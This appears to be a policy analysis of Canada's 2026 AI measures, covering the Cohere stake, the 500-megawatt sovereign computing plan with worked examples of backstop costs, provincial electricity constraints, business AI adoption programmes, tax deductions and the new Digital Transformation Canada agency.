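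The problem has already come up in Parliament over Patrick Pichette, the government's digital transformation chief. He used to sit on Cohere's board and once urged Ottawa to declare the company a national champion. McIntyre (2026), in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*, reported on 20 November that he told MPs he had left the board when he took the government job and had not been in contact with the company since. He said he would stay out of government business involving Cohere. This deals with his personal conflict, but it also keeps the head of digital transformation out of decisions about a leading Canadian AI supplier. It does not address the government's own interest as an owner. Open competitions for contracts, with published reasons for each award, would do more to address that interest.

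Lewis also asked what would happen if Cohere were sold or failed to meet its commitments. Because the government is paying in stages, it can presumably withhold money it hasn't yet paid. But the job and computing targets aren't due until 2030. If Ottawa pays its last instalment in 2028, for example, it will have nothing left to withhold if Cohere misses them. A contract could solve this by requiring interim targets, a financial penalty or a buyback of the shares. If Cohere were sold, the government would normally receive its share of the price, but the buyer might be free to drop the commitments unless the contract bound it too.

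## 5 November 2026: the plan for 500 megawatts of sovereign computing

A week after the deal that put federal money into Cohere, which trains AI models, the government promised in its budget to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign computing. It expects "new financial tools", including backstops and offtake agreements, to attract private capital and expand the country's computing capacity. On 9 November, Scott wrote that the plan's exact nature still appeared to be under development.

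The government promised access to computing but did not say it would build or own a data centre. Private developers would do that, and federal contracts would make it easier for them to borrow and less risky to accept small Canadian customers.

### What the promise leaves open

The plan for 500 megawatts did not include a sum of money. The final cost of a guarantee is uncertain, but a government can cap what it might owe. Hemmadi (2025), in *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre deals*, reported that the $15 billion in the Trudeau government's unlaunched 2024 scheme was meant to generate $45 billion in projects. Without a figure for the new plan, nobody outside the government can make a similar calculation.

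It is also unclear which federal body would sign the contracts. The Canada Infrastructure Bank, a $45 billion institution, has been able to invest in data centres since Budget 2025. Export Development Canada already guarantees loans to exporters, but the government plans to merge it with the Business Development Bank of Canada, according to *Budget 2026: everything, everywhere, all at once* (Soltys, 2026). An organisation in the middle of a merger may be slow to take on an unfamiliar kind of risk.

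The government has not given a date either. *Data Centres Are the New Critical Infrastructure*, a Boston Consulting Group report (Shandal, Singh and colleagues, 2026), says investors want less than 18 to 24 months between the decision to build and the first megawatt. On that schedule, a contract signed in mid-2027 would produce its first capacity around the start of 2029.

Eligibility may matter most. "Canadian AI companies" could range from a ten-person startup to Cohere, or even include the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign firm. Cohere has promised to pay for more computing in Canada. If it could use the new tools for that, the government would be guaranteeing purchases Cohere had already committed to make. "Sovereign" has not yet been defined, so it is also unclear which data centres could take part.

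### Why startups lose the competition for capacity

At the price implied by Bell's project in Saskatchewan, a 20-megawatt site would cost about $830 million, nearly all of it due before the first customer pays. The developer would have to borrow most of that. If the project fails, the lender can seize the building and the chips, but by then the chips may have lost much of their value. The lender therefore wants signed contracts that will bring in enough to repay the loan even if the market weakens. The contracts have to run for several years, with customers who are likely to stay in business that long.

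A large American cloud company can sign for ten years or more and has the cash to pay. A young company often has enough cash for only a year or two, so it can't credibly promise to pay for five years of computing that will start two years from now, even if it has good reason to expect to need it. Because lenders give such a promise little weight, the developer sells to the larger firm. The startup then has trouble raising money, because investors doubt that it can get the computing its product needs. Mullin told Scott that the federal plan seemed aimed at this "chicken-and-egg, Catch-22 problem".

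Companies can therefore build new data centres in Canada without making it easier for Canadian startups to get access to chips. A subsidy like the AI Compute Access Fund lowers a startup's bill, but the data centre developer still doesn't know whether the startup will exist in the fourth year of the contract.

Developers had been asking for another kind of help for at least a year. In November 2025 Solomon said he was seeing "dozens and dozens" of proposed data-centre deals and many requests for a federal backstop. A senior official told Hemmadi that support could include a revenue guarantee, or an agreement to buy capacity for the government's own use. The 2026 plan is close to what Simon Ahdoot, chief executive of the Montreal data-centre company Hypertec, proposed. He wanted the government to underwrite borrowing by developers or their customers rather than fund the buildings directly,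 because "there's a lot of money out there to put into AI".

### How the tools change a lender's risk

Scott reports that the government appears ready to gather startups into pools and guarantee that someone will buy the computing they have committed to. Twenty startups that each want one megawatt can together fill a 20-megawatt site. Pooling also spreads the lender's risk. If one customer with a 30 percent chance of failing rents the whole site, there is a 30 percent chance that all the contracted revenue disappears. With twenty equal customers that each have the same chance of failing, the expected loss is still about 30 percent of the revenue, but the chance that twelve or more fail is only about one in 200, if the failures are independent.

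An offtake agreement addresses the risk that the site will have no customers. The buyer often has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. If the federal government is the buyer, the lender is relying on one of the safest debtors in the world, so it will lend more at a lower interest rate. On a $650 million loan, each percentage point off the rate saves the developer $6.5 million a year. The government gets 20 megawatts of computing to use or resell to startups, but it pays from the first day and bears the loss if nobody wants the capacity.

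With a backstop, the startups remain the buyers. The government pays only when one of them stops paying, and the contract can limit its payment to what the developer fails to recover by renting to someone else. If most of the startups do well, the government pays little or nothing. The lender will value a backstop almost as highly as a federal purchase if it covers the whole loss and pays quickly, but much less if the government can dispute the claim or wait a year while the developer looks for another tenant.

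Both tools move risk from the lender to taxpayers, which can make everyone else less careful. A developer with a full guarantee has little reason to check whether its customers can pay or look hard for replacements. A startup may order more computing than it needs. Governments usually respond by leaving each party with something to lose, for example by covering only 80 percent of a loss, charging a fee for the guarantee or requiring a deposit from the startup.

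Even with a guarantee, startups may not get space in a data centre. The guarantee makes a startup about as safe a customer as a large foreign firm, but the foreign firm may offer a higher price or take the entire site in one contract. As long as they can choose their customers, the government will probably have to limit its support to developers that reserve capacity for Canadian companies.

### Precedents in carbon capture and mining

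The federal government has used similar tools to help start carbon-capture and mining projects. In December 2023 the Canada Growth Fund, a $15 billion federal investment fund, agreed to buy carbon credits from Entropy, a Calgary company that captures carbon dioxide from gas-fired equipment. Entropy earns a credit for each tonne it stores and can sell the credits to companies that have to pay for their emissions in Alberta. The credits' future value was uncertain because their price depends on climate policy, which a later government could weaken. The fund promised $86.50 a tonne for 15 years, for up to 185,000 tonnes a year. In 2025 credits in Alberta traded for less than half that price, so the contract protected Entropy from the low market price and exposed the fund to a loss.

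Budget 2025 set aside $2 billion over five years for a Critical Minerals Sovereign Fund. According to the passage quoted by the Western Standard, the fund can buy shares in mining companies, guarantee their loans and sign offtake agreements. The government also said in October 2025 that it would buy graphite from a mine that Nouveau Monde Graphite planned to build in Quebec.

These examples show that Ottawa knows how to write such contracts, but computing is a harder product to guarantee. A government that has bought too much graphite can store it until the price recovers, and the holder of a carbon credit can usually keep it for several years, but computing time can't be stored. If a chip sits idle today, that revenue is lost, and next year it will compete with newer chips that do more work for the same electricity. The Entropy contract is also small, at about $16 million a year.

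### A worked example

The government has published no terms, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose a pool of startups commits to 20 megawatts for five years at $10 million per megawatt a year, for a total of $1 billion. With about 550 chips per megawatt, that is roughly $2 per chip per hour. The $1 billion would cover little more than construction, electricity and interest, although the building and its grid connection would still be worth something after the five years.

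The government's cost under a full backstop depends on how many buyers fail and on what the developer can get for the capacity they leave behind:

cost = contract value × share of buyers that fail × (1 − resale price as a share of the contract price)

If buyers of 30 percent of the capacity fail at the start, they leave $300 million of payments uncovered. The developer recovers $180 million by renting the space to others at 60 percent of the original price, and the government pays the remaining $120 million. If buyers of 60 percent fail and the space rents for only 20 percent of the original price, the developer recovers $120 million of a $600 million gap. The government then pays $480 million, four times as much as in the first case, although only twice as much capacity lost its buyers.

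| Arrangement | Developer receives, milder case | Government pays, milder case | Developer receives, severe case | Government pays, severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal support | $880 million | Nothing | $520 million | Nothing |
| Backstop covering the whole loss | $1 billion | $120 million | $1 billion | $480 million |
| Backstop covering 80 percent of the loss | $976 million | $96 million | $904 million | $384 million |

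Without support, the severe case leaves the developer with far less than the site cost to build. A lender that takes this case seriously will refuse the loan or demand that the developer put in much more of its own money. The 80 percent backstop removes most of that risk, but the developer still has up to $96 million at stake and so has reason to choose its customers carefully.

If the government bought the 20 megawatts itself and resold them to the same startups at the same price, it would lose the same amounts in both cases. It would also lose money on any capacity that no startup agreed to take.

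If the government supported the full 500 megawatts in this way, the contracts would be worth $25 billion. The milder case would then cost $3 billion and the severe one $12 billion. The lack of a ceiling matters because the cost could vary this much. The government could keep its exposure much smaller by covering only part of each contract, or by supporting a few sites at a time and reusing the same guarantee as early contracts end.

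### Why failures and falling prices come together

AI startups are more likely to fail when computing is plentiful than when it is scarce, which would make it harder for the developer to rent their space to someone else at full price. They tend to fail when investors lose confidence in AI or customers buy less of it, and in either case other companies also want less computing. The failed companies' capacity then comes onto the market all at once. The one-in-200 chance for a pool of twenty startups is also too optimistic for this reason, since twenty AI companies that rely on similar investors and sell similar products are much less diversified than twenty unrelated businesses.

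Falling prices can also cause the failures. A startup that has locked in $10 million per megawatt for five years is in trouble if competitors can later rent newer, better chips for $4 million. It may go out of business, or break the contract while still financially healthy. A guarantee would have to distinguish between these cases, or companies could pass the losses from bad contracts on to the government.

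Treating buyer failures and resale prices as separate risks underestimates the backstop's cost. Suppose the illustrative pool faces two equally likely futures. In the good one, 10 percent of buyers fail and the capacity resells at full price, so the backstop costs nothing. In the bad one, 60 percent fail and the capacity resells at 20 percent of full price, so the backstop costs $480 million. The average cost is $240 million. An official who averaged the failure rates (35 percent) and the resale prices (60 percent) before applying the formula would get only $140 million.

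Falling share prices in the autumn of 2026 gave some reason to take the bad future seriously. On 5 November, the day Champagne tabled the budget, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Investors were worried about how companies would finance AI spending and whether it would pay off. Over October and November, an index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St. A year earlier, Solomon had told an audience that demand for computing would probably keep growing but might not rise smoothly. Hemmadi reported him saying that if "the music stops for a while", the government would need to be as cautious as other investors.

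Share prices are only indirect evidence of the price of renting chips. Ali Asaria's complaint that almost nobody had capacity at any price appeared four days after the Nasdaq fell, so the rental market he described was still extremely tight. But startups and data centres raise money in the same financial markets where investors were selling AI shares. If those investors stay cautious, young companies will find it harder to pay for computing they ordered when money was easy to raise.

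### How large 500 megawatts is

Another 500 megawatts would raise Canada's AI capacity from its present 300 megawatts to 800. All of the country's data centres, including those that do no AI work, had a capacity of about 750 megawatts, according to the Canadian Climate Institute's *Is there a smart way to integrate artificial intelligence data centres*.

The 500-megawatt target is much less impressive next to the largest projects elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in operation, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Canada's target is a little over half of that, and Canada might divide it among several sites.

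Filling 500 megawatts would take roughly a quarter of a million current chips, and estimates of the total capital cost differ a good deal:

- Shandal and colleagues expect the 3,500 to 4,000 megawatts that developers have announced in Canada to cost $80 billion to $110 billion, which implies $11 billion to $14 billion for 500 megawatts.
- Torys' *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment company Brookfield of about $10 million per megawatt for construction and more than $30 million for the computing equipment, or at least $20 billion for 500 megawatts. If Brookfield was counting in American dollars, the total is about $28 billion.
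- Bell's Saskatchewan project implies about $21 billion.

The lower estimate is for "data centres alone" and excludes grid upgrades. It probably also leaves out some of the chips, which make up most of Brookfield's total. So $20 billion or more is the better guide to what private investors would have to provide, and replacing the chips repeatedly would add to that amount.

Bell's plan accounts for much of the growth that developers have announced. At an investment summit in Toronto on 14 September, with Carney present, the company said it would quadruple the capacity of a planned data centre near Regina to 1,200 megawatts. *Bell AI data centre expansion in Sask. announced at investment summit* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported an expected capital investment of more than $50 billion. The provincial government called it the largest private capital investment in Canada's history, according to paNOW's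 *Bell Canada announces major Sask. AI data centre project expansion* (2026), whose photograph shows the site under construction in late August.

Construction had begun before Bell announced the expansion. Bell would add the further 900 megawatts in phases under a non-binding memorandum with the province, according to Telecompaper's *Bell to expand AI Fabric data centre facility in Saskatchewan*. Friesen (2026) points out in *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum* that the expansion still needs customers, power and approvals. Federal guarantees could help Bell find the customers. A pool of Canadian companies with federal support could fill more than half of the extra capacity, although the government hasn't said that the site would qualify.

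### Electricity and the provinces

Running 500 megawatts of equipment at full load for a year would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly as much as 400,000 Canadian homes use. Data centres rarely run at full load, so actual consumption would be somewhat lower. Canada generates around 600 terawatt-hours a year, so the national effect would be small.

Electricity supply is a local constraint because provinces run their own systems, with limited connections between many of them. Data Center Frontier's *Powering Canada's AI Future* finds that spare grid capacity is scarce where developers most want to build. In Saskatchewan, 1,200 megawatts would equal nearly a third of the province's record electricity demand. A federal guarantee can help a developer borrow money there, but it doesn't secure a grid connection.

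Each province has its own way of deciding who gets power. In Quebec, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, the provincial government decides on allocations of five megawatts or more, so even the 20-megawatt site in the example would need its approval. Hemmadi wrote in November 2025 that Quebec and British Columbia were rationing power to data centres. The federal government nevertheless announced in May 2026 that it was advancing work with TELUS on a large data centre in British Columbia (Government of Canada, 2026).

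Alberta has a largely deregulated electricity market, and developers there can build their own gas plants or batteries beside their data centres, which Mondaq's *Six reasons why Canada is emerging as a serious data centre jurisdiction* calls "bring your own power". In March 2025, the province had more than 10,000 megawatts of proposed data centres waiting for a grid connection, far more than anyone expects to be built. It has changed its laws on who pays to connect data centres, and The Logic reported in November 2026 that Alberta was preparing rules to block frivolous proposals.

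Ontario passed a law in 2025 that lets the government set special conditions data centres must meet before they connect to the grid. Torys describes this as an exception to the principle that the province's electricity system treats customers alike. Ontario's grid operator expects data centres to account for 13 percent of new demand by 2035. The Logic reports that the province has also decided to charge new data centres more for power and make them invest in local communities.

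The federal budget does put a lot of money into electricity. Xinhua's *Canada unveils Budget 2026 to kickstart "investment supercycle"* (2026) reports $50 billion to double the country's grid capacity by 2050. *The Liberals pledge $52B more to double Canada's electricity capacity by 2050* (Reevely, 2026) puts the additional spending more exactly at $52 billion, for a total of $115 billion by the 2041–42 fiscal year. About three-quarters of the new money, $38.5 billion, is the estimated cost of extending tax credits for clean electricity and clean technology from 2034 to 2040 and broadening them to cover transmission lines.

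Most of this will come too late for the first of the 500 megawatts. A tax credit that now runs to 2040 helps a utility plan a dam or a long transmission line, and Hydro-Québec had asked for the change. A data centre that opens in 2029 will mostly depend on power plants and lines that already exist or are under construction, or on its own generators.

Gas generators are usually the fastest to build. The Canadian Climate Institute's *Canada's AI and electricity strategies can—and should—be mutually reinforcing* warns that data centres could raise electricity rates and lock in new sources of emissions. If efficient gas plants supplied all 4.4 terawatt-hours, they would emit about 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 0.25 percent of Canada's emissions. About 80 percent of Canada's electricity comes from sources that emit no carbon, but the share varies by province, so the same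 data centre could cause much lower emissions in Quebec or Manitoba than in Saskatchewan or Alberta.

Other electricity customers face a risk similar to the lender's. A utility that builds a power line and a power plant for a data centre has to recover the cost over decades. If the data centre closes after five years, households and other businesses pay the rest. A federal backstop on the startups' computing bills would help keep the data centre in business, but it would give the utility some protection only until the guaranteed contracts ended. Provinces can protect ratepayers more directly by requiring deposits or long-term minimum payments from data centres.

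A large customer that pays its full costs can help finance a bigger grid that everyone uses, which is a good reply to the fear of higher rates. For this reason, the institute also thinks data centres could become "anchor tenants" for cleaner electricity systems. Shandal and colleagues accept that every gigawatt used for computing is unavailable for housing or industry unless someone builds new generation to match. The outcome depends on provincial rules, though Ottawa can influence it somewhat through the conditions it attaches to its support. Kervin (2026) reported in September, in *Canada sets framework for responsible data centre development*, that under new federal principles, data centres should protect ratepayers, limit water use and show local benefits. The government could require developers to meet these principles before it guarantees their contracts.

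Local consent may be as hard to get as electricity. In an Angus Reid poll of about 1,800 Canadians published on 1 June 2026, 68 percent said they would oppose a large AI data centre near their home, Global News reported. But 46 percent agreed that Canada needs domestic AI infrastructure for its sovereignty, so some respondents evidently held both views.

### Does Canada need it?

The technology industry's response was largely favourable. Mullin called 500 megawatts a "reasonable target" because it "would be quite a lot right now" but might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. He has relevant experience but helped design the strategy that this plan extends. Jaxson Khan of the consultancy Aperture AI told Scott that countries everywhere were trying urgently to secure computing, and that the plan could give Canada a strong competitive advantage if the government set the terms well.

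The forecast by Shandal and colleagues only partly supports Mullin. They expect Canadian users to need about 1,300 megawatts of AI capacity by 2030. Five hundred megawatts would be 38 percent of that, and half of the increase from today's level. Those users include banks, hospitals and governments as well as startups and other AI companies, so a programme that reserved 500 megawatts for AI companies alone could be too large. If demand grows much faster than forecast, as it often has for AI computing, Mullin will be right.

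The same report gives critics a stronger argument. When it appeared in July, developers had already announced 3,500 to 4,000 megawatts for 2030, about three times what Canadians would need, and Bell's expansion has since added to the total. Critics can ask why taxpayers should guarantee purchases when the country is about to have more computing than it can use. One answer is that many of these projects will never be built, because each needs customers before it can borrow. Another is that developers may sell the capacity abroad. The report describes exports as the larger opportunity and forecasts foreign demand of 1,700 to 6,700 megawatts. Its co-authors include the chief executive of a power company, which would gain from growth in exports.

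These answers imply different programmes. If the main danger is that projects will collapse for lack of customers, the government should use its guarantees to get new sites built. If Canadian startups are losing out to foreign buyers at sites that developers would build anyway, reserving part of those sites for Canadians would be enough and should cost less. The budget's wording covers both aims, promising access for companies and more capacity.

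Founders' accounts of a computing shortage are good evidence that one exists now. BetaKit reported in November that demand for the AI Compute Access Fund far exceeded its original $300 million, but this is weaker evidence because companies apply for more computing when the government pays at least half the bill. Neither is much evidence about whether there will be a shortage in 2029, when the first new capacity might open.

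Critics also question whether data centres are a good use of scarce capital and power. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian public-policy magazine, warned that investments in AI infrastructure could continue to add little to the economy on net while putting more strain on the grid. Data centres employ few people once they are running, and much of the money spent on them goes to foreign chip makers. Supporters reply that most of the benefit comes from the companies that use the computing. That is plausible if a startup would otherwise have moved to the United States or shut down, but much less so if it could easily have rented the same chips from a data centre in Ohio.

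The cost to the government depends heavily on whether the shortage lasts. While almost nobody can find capacity, a developer who loses a startup as a customer can rent that capacity to someone else within weeks at full price, so the guarantee costs almost nothing. The government would have to pay large sums only if computing became plentiful and cheap, and by then startups would no longer need its help. Short contracts and a gradual start would limit that risk, but lenders want long contracts, and a gradual start would do little for companies that need chips now.

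## The budget's measures to speed AI adoption in business and the public service

New data centres need customers, but most Canadian businesses say they don't use AI. The government's target in AI for All is to raise business adoption from about 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. Most of the money aimed directly at that target came before Budget 2026. The budget's largest measure for business is a tax deduction for nearly every kind of investment. Much of the budget's AI effort outside computing goes into the government's own technology.

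### How many businesses use AI

The 12 percent appears to come from Statistics Canada's quarterly survey of business conditions. In the spring of 2025, about 12.2 percent of businesses surveyed said they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months, twice the share of a year earlier. The starting point was about a year old when the government published its strategy in June 2026, and the share had probably risen by then. The Department of Finance headed one page of the new budget "AI investment and adoption are accelerating".

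Other counts give very different results. CPA Ontario, the province's professional body for accountants, says that 12 percent of all businesses and 8 percent of small and mid-sized ones have formally integrated AI into their operations. Those two figures can hardly come from the same count, because firms with fewer than 500 employees make up more than 99 percent of Canadian businesses. Even if every larger firm used AI, the overall share would be barely above 8 percent. The Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC) found that a much larger share of small and mid-sized businesses, 30 percent, use generative tools, which write text or make images. Hemmadi and Osman (2026) reported that finding in *Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* on the day the strategy appeared.

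The estimates probably differ because the survey questions differ. A plumber who asks a chatbot to reword an invoice is using a generative tool, but might well tell Statistics Canada that the firm does not use AI to deliver its services. Smaller firms are already halfway to 60 percent by BDC's measure, but by the 8 percent measure their use has to grow more than sevenfold. The government could also reach its target through shallow uses like the plumber's, which are inexpensive but add little to what businesses produce.

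Among firms that haven't adopted AI, 78 percent say they don't see how it applies to their business. CPA Ontario notes that the strategy treats these firms as unsure where to start rather than opposed to AI. That is plausible for many of them, but others may be right that AI doesn't apply to their business, since adoption varies widely by industry. Roughly a third of firms in information and professional services reported using AI in 2025, but very few hotels and restaurants did. Either way, cheaper financing is unlikely to persuade an owner who sees no use for AI.

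### What the growth forecast requires

The government expects its strategy to raise Canada's gross domestic product by 3 percent, worth almost $200 billion cumulatively by 2031. It attributes the gain to higher labour productivity and to the creation and sale of new AI products and services. It is unclear how much of this growth the government would expect without the strategy.

The $200 billion must be a total over several years, because Canada's economy produces a little over $3 trillion a year and 3 percent of that is only about $100 billion. Some summaries mistakenly equate the two figures. If the gain reaches 3 percent in 2031, that year would account for about half of the $200 billion, and the four years before it would account for the rest, at an average of $25 billion each. Because the gains would start so slowly, the forecast will be hard to check before the end of the decade.

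The forecast also requires large gains from each business that adopts AI. On a straight path from 12 percent in 2026 to 60 percent in 2034, about 42 percent of businesses would use AI by 2031, a rise of 30 percentage points. If the new users were of average size and produced the whole gain, each would have to raise its output by about a tenth. Some firms will manage that, but it is an ambitious average for 30 percent of businesses to reach within five years. The forecast would be easier to meet if the new users were mostly large companies, or if existing users got much more out of better models.

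The jobs figure is less precise. ISED's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises to "help create up to 250,000 new jobs" through AI adoption by 2031, a little over 1 percent of Canadian employment. The Prime Minister of Canada dropped the "up to" and called them "AI-related jobs". Wealth Professional's *Carney launches Canada's AI for All strategy* cites a forecast that AI could first eliminate more than half a million jobs. Both forecasts could be correct if the government counts only the jobs that AI creates, and it could then meet its target even if total employment fell. Total employment would rise only if customers bought enough extra output to outweigh the labour that businesses save.

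### Advice, financing and training

The seven federal regional development agencies run the main adoption programme. They already had $200 million to help firms adopt AI or turn it into products to sell, and in June the government added $500 million. The funding resembles a loan and ranges from $125,000 to $5 million, depending on the province and the project. Because the programme was already running, the agencies could use the extra money without designing a new one. It is unclear how much of the $500 million they have committed.

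BDC runs a second programme, LIFT, which the government announced in April 2026. It has $500 million for more than 1,000 small and mid-sized businesses. An industry adviser helps each firm work out where AI would be useful, and BDC then finances the installation. Starting with advice suits the 78 percent better than offering money alone. BDC also says firms without AI are forgoing about $150 billion in GDP, but it lends to those firms and so has an interest in a high estimate.

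Neither programme can reach many businesses. If every firm took the minimum of $125,000, the regional agencies' $700 million would help 5,600 of them, and LIFT would help about a thousand more. Canada has more than a million businesses with employees, so reaching 60 percent means persuading roughly half a million more to adopt AI. The programmes can work at that scale only if competitors and suppliers copy the firms that receive funding.

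In the 2025 election campaign, the Liberals promised small and mid-sized businesses a 20 percent rebate on what they spent to adopt AI, but Hemmadi and Osman found that the government had left it out of the strategy. The rebate would have reached far more firms, and officials would not have had to judge each project. But it would also have paid many businesses for purchases they were going to make anyway, and its cost would have been hard to cap.

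Training costs less per person. In its strategy, the government promises free introductory courses online, sessions through libraries and community organisations, and up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements for young people. It also wants every post-secondary student to have access to "trusted AI agents", and plans a tool that small firms can use to assess whether they are ready for AI. In the spring it renewed CanCode, which teaches digital skills to children, with $30 million over two years. The introductory courses could help an owner who can't yet see a use for AI, but they offer much less than the owner would need to reorganise a warehouse or a law office around it.

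### The tax measures

Carney announced the Productivity Mega Deduction on 15 September 2026, seven weeks before it appeared in the budget. *Prime Minister Carney introduces new Productivity Mega Deduction to boost Canada's advantage* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) called Canada the most competitive country in the G7 for new business investment.

A business normally deducts the cost of a machine or a building from its taxable profit over many years. The budget's "Productivity Mega Deduction" lets it deduct the whole cost of most assets in the first year it can use them. A narrower deduction in Budget 2025 covered about 15 percent of capital investment. The new one covers about 65 percent, including software, computers and research as well as pipelines, aircraft and railway track, according to Canadian Shield Institute's *The 'Productivity Mega Deduction' Really is Huge* (2026). The government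 estimates that it will cost $36 billion over five years (Hislop, *Canada Hopes to Attract Energy Investments With $36-Billion "Productivity Mega Deduction"*, 2026). Xinhua reported that the budget's tax changes together roughly halve the marginal effective tax rate, which is approximately the share of an extra investment project's return that goes to tax. It was 13 percent and falls to 6.4 percent.

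Letting companies deduct an asset's full cost at once benefits buyers of long-lived assets more than buyers of AI chips, which last only a few years. If a profitable Ontario company taxed at 26.5 percent buys $1 million of servers, deducting the full cost at once saves it $265,000 in tax that year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the same total in yearly instalments of $53,000. At 7 percent interest, getting the money early is worth about $32,000, or 3 percent of the price. For $1 million of pipeline that the company would otherwise deduct over 25 years, the benefit is about $133,000, or 13 percent. Real tax schedules allow larger deductions in the early years, which reduces both gains, but the gain is still largest for long-lived assets.

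The gain for AI hardware is even smaller because Ottawa already let companies deduct the cost of computers immediately, under a temporary rule due to expire at the end of 2026. Most firms that adopt AI also buy little equipment. They pay for subscriptions or cloud computing, which they can already deduct in full as an ordinary expense. Data-centre developers have more to gain from the deduction, but only once they have profits to offset.

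The SR&ED research tax credit that Kervin highlighted pays back part of what a company spends trying to solve a technical problem that has no known solution. A firm that trains a new model to find faults in welds may be able to claim its engineers' wages, but a factory that buys the finished product can't claim the purchase. The credit therefore supports the development of AI in Canada more than its use. The Canada Growth Incentive, the tax break for entrepreneurs and investors, is even less directly tied to AI use. It may bring money to AI startups and other young companies, but it gives an established retailer no new reason to use AI.

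| Measure | When the government announced it | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regional agencies' AI programme, $200 million plus $500 million | Addition in June 2026 | Pays firms to adopt AI or bring it to market |
| LIFT, $500 million | April 2026 | Advice and financing for adopting AI |
| Free courses and placements | June 2026 | AI skills |
| Productivity Mega Deduction, $36 billion over five years | September 2026 | Investment in general, including computers and software |
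| Changes to the research credit | Budget 2026 | Research in general, including AI development |
| Canada Growth Incentive | Budget 2026 | Investment in young companies in general |

The deduction will cost about 30 times as much as the regional programme and LIFT combined. A decent argument for that choice is that officials don't know whether a particular sawmill would gain more from AI or from a better saw, and a general deduction leaves the decision to the owner. But it gives most to companies that already have large profits and capital budgets. The leader of the New Democrats attacked it, saying "Christmas came early for the billionaires", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal budget unveils new tax measures aimed at growing businesses in Canada* (2026).

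### The government as a customer

Ottawa can also encourage Canadian AI companies by buying from them. A first federal contract gives a young company revenue and a customer it can cite when selling abroad. The government promised in AI for All to act as a "strategic anchor customer". It had already announced a new procurement policy for small and mid-sized businesses in its spring economic update (BetaKit, *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed*, 2026).

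Ottawa has a poor record of buying from innovative companies. Hemmadi and Osman note that in February 2024 it gutted its last programme for doing so, after departments consistently failed to spend what they were supposed to. The programme had rules and a budget, but a department manager gains little by choosing an unknown startup, and if the product fails, has to explain why the department didn't buy from an established supplier. Startups have also long complained that the paperwork favours large multinationals, according to *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency* (Hemmadi, 2026). The government now wants one organisation to take over much of the buying.

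### Digital Transformation Canada

Prime Minister Carney launched Digital Transformation Canada at the start of September 2026 under Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google. Carney tasked it with spreading shared systems across departments, giving public servants better tools, and using federal purchasing to help Canadian digital and AI companies grow. It reports to Joël Lightbound, the minister of government transformation, public works and procurement.

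Nearly all of Digital Transformation Canada already existed. The largest part is Shared Services Canada, which has run the government's data centres, networks and email since 2011. The Canadian Digital Service, a small team that designs online services, comes from the federal employment department. Some other functions come from the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets rules for the public service, and from the procurement department.

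When one body writes the rules for technology, another buys it and a third operates it, a department with a failing system may have nobody who can repair it. The merger could fix that, but Ottawa created Shared Services Canada for much the same reasons, and in 2015 the auditor general found that it had made limited progress and couldn't reliably show what it had saved. The merger will also leave staff with less time for AI in 2027, while they settle new reporting lines and budgets.

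The government plans a Digital Transformation Canada Act, according to Pringle (2026) in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*. Much of the merger doesn't have to wait for Parliament, because Cabinet can move units between departments by order. The act would matter most if it let the organisation require other departments to use a common system. Without that power, Pichette would have to persuade deputy ministers who run their own budgets and answer to their own ministers.

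Carney has used this model several times, creating an agency for a priority and recruiting a prominent executive to run it. Hemmadi lists new federal bodies for major projects, housing and defence purchasing, and says the head of the defence agency is reportedly leaving because of frustration with the bureaucracy. Before his appointment, Pichette urged Ottawa to let an AI-focused department make purchases faster and with less paperwork, which would reduce such frustration. Some of that paperwork is waste, but auditors rely on some of it to find out who chose a supplier and why. Those records matter more than usual here because of Pichette's past ties to Cohere.

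### The fund and the fellowship

The Government Transformation Fund has $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. Shared Services Canada, the main federal IT department, requested $2.36 billion for 2026–27, according to its *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (OGGO)*. The fund therefore adds a little over 8 percent to what the department already spends, mostly on keeping systems running.

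Pringle describes the fund as money for adopting AI, but in the budget passages he quotes, the government promises more broadly to accelerate "transformative" IT projects that improve services and make the public service more productive. Replacing an old database would qualify, as would buying a language model, and the database may have to come first. Shared Services Canada lists moving off outdated systems among its priorities for the year, and an AI agent can't do much with a benefits file it can't safely read or change. Osborne, of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank concerned with economic sovereignty, calls the idea promising but short on detail. She would like departments to build tools with Canadian providers, as France did with a secure communications platform for its public servants, and warns that the fund could instead pay for more rented foreign software.

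Reports differ on the cost of the fellowship, which will bring technical experts and academics into government for short assignments. Pringle puts it at $17.6 million over five years and Osborne at $21.8 million. Neither gives a breakdown that would explain the gap, but it makes little practical difference. If each fellow costs $200,000 a year, the lower figure would pay for about 18 fellows at a time and the higher one for about 22.

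Twenty good engineers could improve a few important projects and help officials judge whether a product is as useful as its vendor claims, but they can't modernise an organisation of more than 300,000 people. Fellows who advise on purchases and then return to the technology industry may also favour a past or future employer, so their value depends partly on which decisions the government excludes them from.

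### AI tools that departments already use

The federal government already uses AI. Its first public register of AI systems, published in November 2025, listed around 400, from research prototypes to tools in daily use. Immigration officials use automated systems to sort some visa applications. The Translation Bureau offers machine translation to departments, and Shared Services Canada built CANChat, an in-house chatbot for public servants. According to a Government of Canada transcript, Scott Jones, then president of Shared Services Canada, told a parliamentary committee that the department was mainly responsible for deploying AI tools and automation across government.

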